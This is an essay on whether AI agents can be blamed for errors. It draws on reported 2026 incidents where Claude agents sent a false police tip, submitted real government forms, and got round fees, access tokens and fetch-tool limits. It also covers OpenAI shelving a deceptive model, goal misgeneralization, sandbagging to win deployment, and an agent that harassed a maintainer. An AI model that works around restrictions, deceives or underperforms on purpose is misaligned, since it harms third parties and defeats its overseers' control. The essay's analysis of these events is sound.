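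The tip went to spam and no detective saw it. According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, Anthropic discovered it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October (8 October, according to Lior). The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Nobody at Anthropic knew about the tip for the first 72 days, which suggests poor monitoring. Poor monitoring doesn't explain the last nine days, when the company already knew. It may have been checking what else had gone wrong, but the surgeons in Bosk's study would have expected to be told at once.

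The police complained to Anthropic and to technology companies in general. They wanted better safeguards and faster reporting from the companies, but made no demands of Claude.

### Persistence

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) sorts the incidents the company found into four groups. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got round a token or a fee that restricted access to data, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its own web-fetching tool.

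Lior describes a research model that had to practise on a copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model submitted the form on the real government website. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, a Russian-language news report citing Bloomberg, adds that Anthropic's agents sent 20 visa applications through the US State Department's website. All 20 were incomplete, and nobody processed them.

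Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence". The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) quotes the company's definition: when Claude can't complete a task as given, it "works around a restriction instead of stopping". The false tip doesn't fit this definition very well, because the form loaded and there was no restriction to work around. The model that went looking for the real government form did meet an obstacle, and a person in its place would have understood that the copy existed so that nobody would practise on the real form. Although the false tip sounds worse in a headline, the second case looks more like wrongdoing for this reason.

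Anthropic judged that the October incidents had minimal real-world impact and were significantly less severe than some cybersecurity incidents it had disclosed in July and September. It had found "recklessness" in those earlier incidents, which it defined as a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. The US government's new AI oversight body, the Super Intelligence Force, described the October incidents more harshly, as unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems. Fraud normally requires an intention to deceive, and nobody has shown that Claude had one when it filled in the tip form.

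Anthropic is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company has also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

### The model that OpenAI held back

On 28 September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the Journal, the problems included more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks.

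OpenAI could hold Astra back without deciding whether it was to blame for anything, just as a car company can hold back a car whose brakes fail a test without thinking the car has done wrong. OpenAI only had to predict that the model would keep behaving this way once millions of people were using it. But an employee who deceived people and exceeded their authority would have breached a duty, which a car with faulty brakes has not. It is unclear whether "deceived" and "exceeded their authority" mean the same thing when engineers apply them to a model.

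OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes the tests the company used for its GPT-6.2 models. One group of tests covers circumventing restrictions, such as bypassing an explicit denial of access. Another covers misleading users, for example by concealing an obstacle that prevented the model from finishing a task. An agent that got round a newspaper's paywall and openly reported doing so would fail only the first kind of test. If it instead stopped at the paywall and pretended to have read the article, it would fail only the second, for lying to cover an innocent failure, much as a surgical resident might hide an accidentally cut bile duct.

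### Failing at a task and succeeding at the wrong one

Such an act might be more than a malfunction because the system failed to do what its developers wanted by doing something else competently. A printer that jams has only failed to print, but the model that found the real government website when the copy didn't load had to understand the page, find a substitute and complete the form.

AI researchers drew this contrast in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game called CoinRun, rewarding it for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent still jumped over obstacles and avoided monsters, which showed that it had learned to play. But it often ran past the coin to the end of the level, because it had learned the wrong goal.

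Langosco and colleagues distinguished this from an ordinary failure to cope with new conditions. An agent that fell into the first pit on an unfamiliar level would have lost its ability. In *goal misgeneralization*, the ability carries over to the new situation but the intended goal doesn't. In another of their games, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened with a key. Keys were scarce in training, and when the researchers supplied more keys than chests, the agent kept collecting keys it didn't need.

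Rohin Shah and colleagues at DeepMind argued in the same year that goal misgeneralization can happen even when the reward is correct. They trained an agent to visit coloured spheres in a particular order, alongside a partner that already knew the order. Following the partner worked perfectly in training. When they replaced the partner with one that used the wrong order, the agent still followed it, collecting one penalty after another. The reward was correct, but it couldn't distinguish "visit the spheres in the right order" from "follow the partner", because both produced the same behaviour in training.

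Persistence could have a similar origin. Lior points out that these systems learn partly by trial and error, with rewards for success. If finishing the task earned a reward in training and restrictions rarely mattered, then "finish the task" and "finish the task within the rules" would have earned about the same rewards.

But pursuing the wrong goal competently isn't yet wrongdoing. Like the teacher who thought "recieve" was correct, the CoinRun agent did well by the standard it had, but that standard was wrong. Nobody had told it to stop for the coin. Anthropic uses the term "agentic misalignment" for something more serious, in which a model pursues a motivation of its own against a user's instructions, for instance by protecting another model or steering a human coworker. Because the model has the instruction and acts against it, this is closer to what people blame in one another. The model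 that got round a fee to reach some data seems to lie between the two.

Amaya's test for the forgetful friend, asking what would have corrected the mistake, is useful here too. If adding "don't submit forms" to the instructions would have stopped Claude from sending the tip, the fault was mostly in the instructions. But if Claude would have worked around that instruction as well, the fault was in something that more instructions were unlikely to fix.

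### Bias and scatter

A single incident can't show whether an agent has a wrong goal or just made a mistake that time. In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Alexander Hägele and colleagues proposed a way to tell the two apart by running a model on the same task many times and splitting its error into bias and variance. *Bias* is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and *variance* is how much its results scatter around their own average. An archer whose arrows land in a tight group to the left of the target has a large bias and little variance, while one whose arrows scatter widely around the target has little bias and a large variance.

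For numerical answers, the average squared error is the square of the bias plus the variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share that comes from variance the model's *incoherence*:

incoherence = variance ÷ (bias² + variance)

Suppose a model estimates the weight of a parcel. In three runs out of four it is exactly right, and in the fourth it is 0.8 kg too high. Its average error is 0.2 kg, so the squared bias is 0.2², or 0.04. The average squared error is 0.8² ÷ 4, or 0.16. The remaining 0.12, or 75% of the average squared error, is variance. A second model that is 0.4 kg too high in every run has the same average squared error, but none of it is variance.

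The two models need different fixes. Subtracting 0.4 from every answer makes the second model perfect, but no constant adjustment would do that for the first. Running the first model several times and taking the middle answer would usually help. This is harder with actions, because an agent that has already sent a form to the police can't take the middle of four attempts.

Hägele and colleagues found that the longer models spent reasoning and acting, the more of their error came from inconsistency. Larger models tended to be more consistent on easy tasks but were often less consistent on hard ones. From this they predicted that AI failures will sometimes resemble industrial accidents, and that the steady pursuit of a wrong goal is less likely. The models they tested, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, are now well over a year old. The best models have since improved greatly on many tasks,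 so the trend may no longer hold.

Whether an error is biased or scattered does not settle whether it is blameworthy. A kitchen scale that always reads 10 grams too heavy is purely biased, and so is a CoinRun agent that runs past the coin every time. Consistency shows that something stable produced the error, which could equally be a wrong goal, a false belief or a bent spring. Someone who has always thought that a street runs north when it runs east will send every tourist the wrong way while sincerely trying to help.

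Scatter can also hide real wrongdoing. Suppose a man lies to his wife about where he has been on one evening in four, and we count the truth as 1 and a lie as 0. His average is 0.75, which gives a squared bias of 0.0625 and a variance of 0.1875, so 75% of his "error" is scatter. He has the same score as the model with the parcel, and his wife would not find it much of a defence. (For a yes-or-no outcome like this, the score always equals the share of occasions on which the person got it right, so it adds nothing to the frequency of lying.)

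A poor result may also be deliberate. In *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Kumari reports Anthropic's warning that a model might underperform in an assessment to improve its chances of deployment. Its failure would then not be evidence of inability.

### What blame would require

Measurements of error leave out most of what matters for blame. Philosophers disagree about the details, but they usually ask whether someone understood what they were doing, had control over it, and can answer for it to others.

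In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2026) argues that an agent must act intentionally, understand and respect the norms that govern it, and bear the consequences of its actions, and that others must be able to hold it accountable. He thinks humans meet these conditions and current AI systems meet none of them. The philosopher Carissa Véliz reached a similar conclusion in 2021, arguing that algorithms aren't moral agents because they can't feel anything. In her view, something that has never been hurt can't properly understand why it matters not to hurt others.

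Christian List, another philosopher, was more open to the idea in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, also from 2021. He argued that people hold companies responsible even though a company has no feelings beyond those of its members. On his account, an agent can be responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can judge the options and controls which one it takes. An AI system could in principle meet these conditions.

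For the false tip, understanding is the most puzzling of the conditions. Lior writes that the model has no common sense to fall back on. Yet almost any current language model, when asked whether it is acceptable to send the police an invented eyewitness account, will answer that it isn't and give good reasons. So the model probably contained the norm, but the norm had no effect when the form appeared. In a person, Amaya would call this a failure to use knowledge, like that of the friend who drove home instead of to the hospital. Véliz could reply that a model can recite a reason without grasping it. That may be so, but we would normally accept the same reasons from a person as evidence of understanding.

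Showing that Claude could have acted differently isn't enough to show that it had control. If it sent the tip in one run and would have left the form alone in three others, it could in a sense have refrained, but a coin that lands heads could also have landed tails. The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza suggested that the relevant kind of control is responsiveness to reasons, meaning that the person would have acted differently if given a good reason to. There is some evidence of this in models. OpenAI reports that models which often reason about what a test is looking for respect warnings more in real use than in comparable tests. So they respond to more than the wording of a warning, though it isn't clear that they respond to the reason for it.

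The case for blaming an AI agent seems weakest when it comes to whether the agent can answer for its conduct. In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) borrow a definition of accountability as a relationship in which one party must explain and justify its conduct, and the other can ask questions, pass judgment and impose consequences. They argue that an AI system can't be a party to this relationship because nobody can sue or imprison it, and it can't feel remorse.

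The first two of these obstacles are weaker than the third. People often blame the dead, though nobody can sue or imprison them either. Legislators could also change the law, as they did when they let people sue companies. Remorse is different because it is part of what an injured person wants from an apology. Claude could write the Philadelphia police a graceful apology, but it could write an equally graceful one for something it hadn't done, and the model that wrote it would probably have no memory of the tip.

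None of this proves that an AI system could never deserve blame, but the case for blaming Claude Haiku 4.5 for the tip is very weak. Nothing in the incident suggests ill will towards the victim's family, and indifference is a fault only in something that could have cared. Anthropic took what Strawson called the objective attitude, treating the model as something to manage rather than quarrel with. The company began changing its training and cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

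### Claude's mistakes in its constitution

Anthropic writes about Claude differently in the constitution it published for its models in January 2026, which it uses in training to describe the character it wants them to have. The company accepts that Claude will make mistakes, including some with high stakes. It wants Claude to care about the consequences, take ownership of its mistakes and learn from them as an ethically mature adult would, but "without excessive anxiety, self-flagellation, or perfectionism".

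"Ownership" is a word for people who answer for what they do, so the passage could be read as a claim that Claude is responsible for its errors, but it makes just as much sense as advice about conduct. A model that admits its errors is more useful than one that hides them, whether or not anyone could rightly resent the model, and Bosk's attendings also wanted their residents to admit errors. The warning against self-flagellation is also practical. People who are terrified of failing sometimes cheat to avoid it, and a model that had learned to treat every unfinished task as a disgrace might well look for a way around the next restriction. In the constitution, Anthropic tells Claude that it is fine to report that it can't do a task as specified.

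In the same document, Anthropic describes itself as ultimately responsible for Claude. It can still want Claude to own up to its mistakes, just as a hospital can answer for a nurse's error and want the nurse to own up to it. The false tip doesn't show how well the constitution works, because Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5 about three months before publishing the constitution.

### The responsibility gap

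The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that sometimes nobody deserves blame for what a machine does. He thought people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can control and predict it, and a machine that learns from experience will do things that neither its maker nor its operator could have foreseen. The machine isn't responsible either, so there is a *responsibility gap*. Robert Sparrow gave the best-known example in 2007, in which an autonomous weapon deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. It seems unfair to blame the programmer, who couldn't predict this, or the commander, who didn't order it, and pointless to punish the weapon.

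Gaius could have answered this argument with the case of the muleteer, who was at fault for taking out mules he couldn't control, even though he couldn't stop them once they had bolted. Similarly, someone who releases a machine knowing that nobody can predict what it will do has taken a foreseeable risk, even if nobody could have foreseen the particular disaster. The philosopher Daniel Tigard also denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He argues that people have many ways of holding one another responsible and can adapt them to new cases.

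This answer fits the Philadelphia case very well. Lior worries that when a company can't control its agent and nobody else clearly does, no one may be legally responsible for the harm it causes. That could happen, but here Anthropic chose to run the test on random live pages, wrote the list of prohibitions and kept the records in which it later found the tip. Although it didn't foresee a false tip about a murder, it could easily have foreseen that a model with permission to submit forms would submit one that somebody would read.

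*No One to Blame* describes a harder case, in which an AI agent attacked a volunteer maintainer of an open-source project on its own initiative after the maintainer rejected code it had submitted. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free, open-source software that anyone can use to run an AI agent. It used an invented human identity, and nobody could identify the person running it, so the only known party was the agent itself, which couldn't be held accountable. Nguyen and colleagues used earlier research and 27 interviews with AI professionals to list 20 conditions that can make accountability unachievable, and they found 17 of them in this case.

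They say that accountability in such a setting is unachievable "regardless of effort", but they also accept that it could become possible if the setting changed. Somebody had started the agent and could have stopped it. If the law had required operators to register their agents, as it requires drivers to display a number plate, the maintainer would have had someone to complain to. The obstacle here is that the operator is unidentified, and the agent's inability to feel remorse has little to do with it.

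John Danaher identified a *retribution gap* that registration wouldn't close. When people suffer a serious harm, they often want somebody punished, but if the only human involved made a small, ordinary misjudgment, nobody may deserve as much punishment as they want. The father who forgot his daughter in the car is in a similar position, because his fault seems so much smaller than the result. The danger is that people will blame whoever is nearest, as the mock jurors sometimes did when they moved the AI's share of the fault onto the victim.

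### Liability for a defective product

People can get compensation before any of these disputes is settled. The European Union adopted a revised Product Liability Directive in 2024. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into their own law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. Older products stay under a 1985 directive, which left it unclear whether software was a product. The new directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product and its developer as the manufacturer.

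A person claiming compensation must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The claimant doesn't have to show that anyone was careless. This liability is stricter than in the cases of Mrs Weston, whose driving a court compared with a careful driver's, and Air Canada, which lost because it hadn't taken reasonable care. A developer that had tested its agent more thoroughly than any rival would still have to pay if a defect in the agent caused damage.

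Suppose somebody asks an AI agent to free up space on a laptop. The agent can't delete a protected folder, so it works around the protection and destroys fifteen years of family photographs. The owner doesn't need to know whether the agent had learned a wrong goal or made a single error, or whether it understood what the photographs meant. If the developer won't hand over relevant evidence under a court order, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can presume the same when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is likely. The legislators also anticipated the argument that nobody could have predicted what a learning system would do. They state in the directive's preamble that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

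One defence, which looks a little like an excuse, lets a developer escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time. Member states may restrict this defence. The test is what anyone could have known, so a developer can't rely on its own ignorance. After the reports of October 2026, a developer would find it hard to argue that nobody knew agents could work around restrictions.

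The directive also leaves out many of the harms agents can cause people. It covers death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data that the owner doesn't use for professional purposes. The owner of the photographs could claim, but a company whose agent deleted its business records could not. The directive doesn't cover a lost reputation or a wasted police investigation either. If a false tip like Claude's led to the arrest of an innocent man in Paris or Berlin, but did him no physical or psychiatric harm, he would have to rely on other law and would probably have to prove that somebody was at fault.
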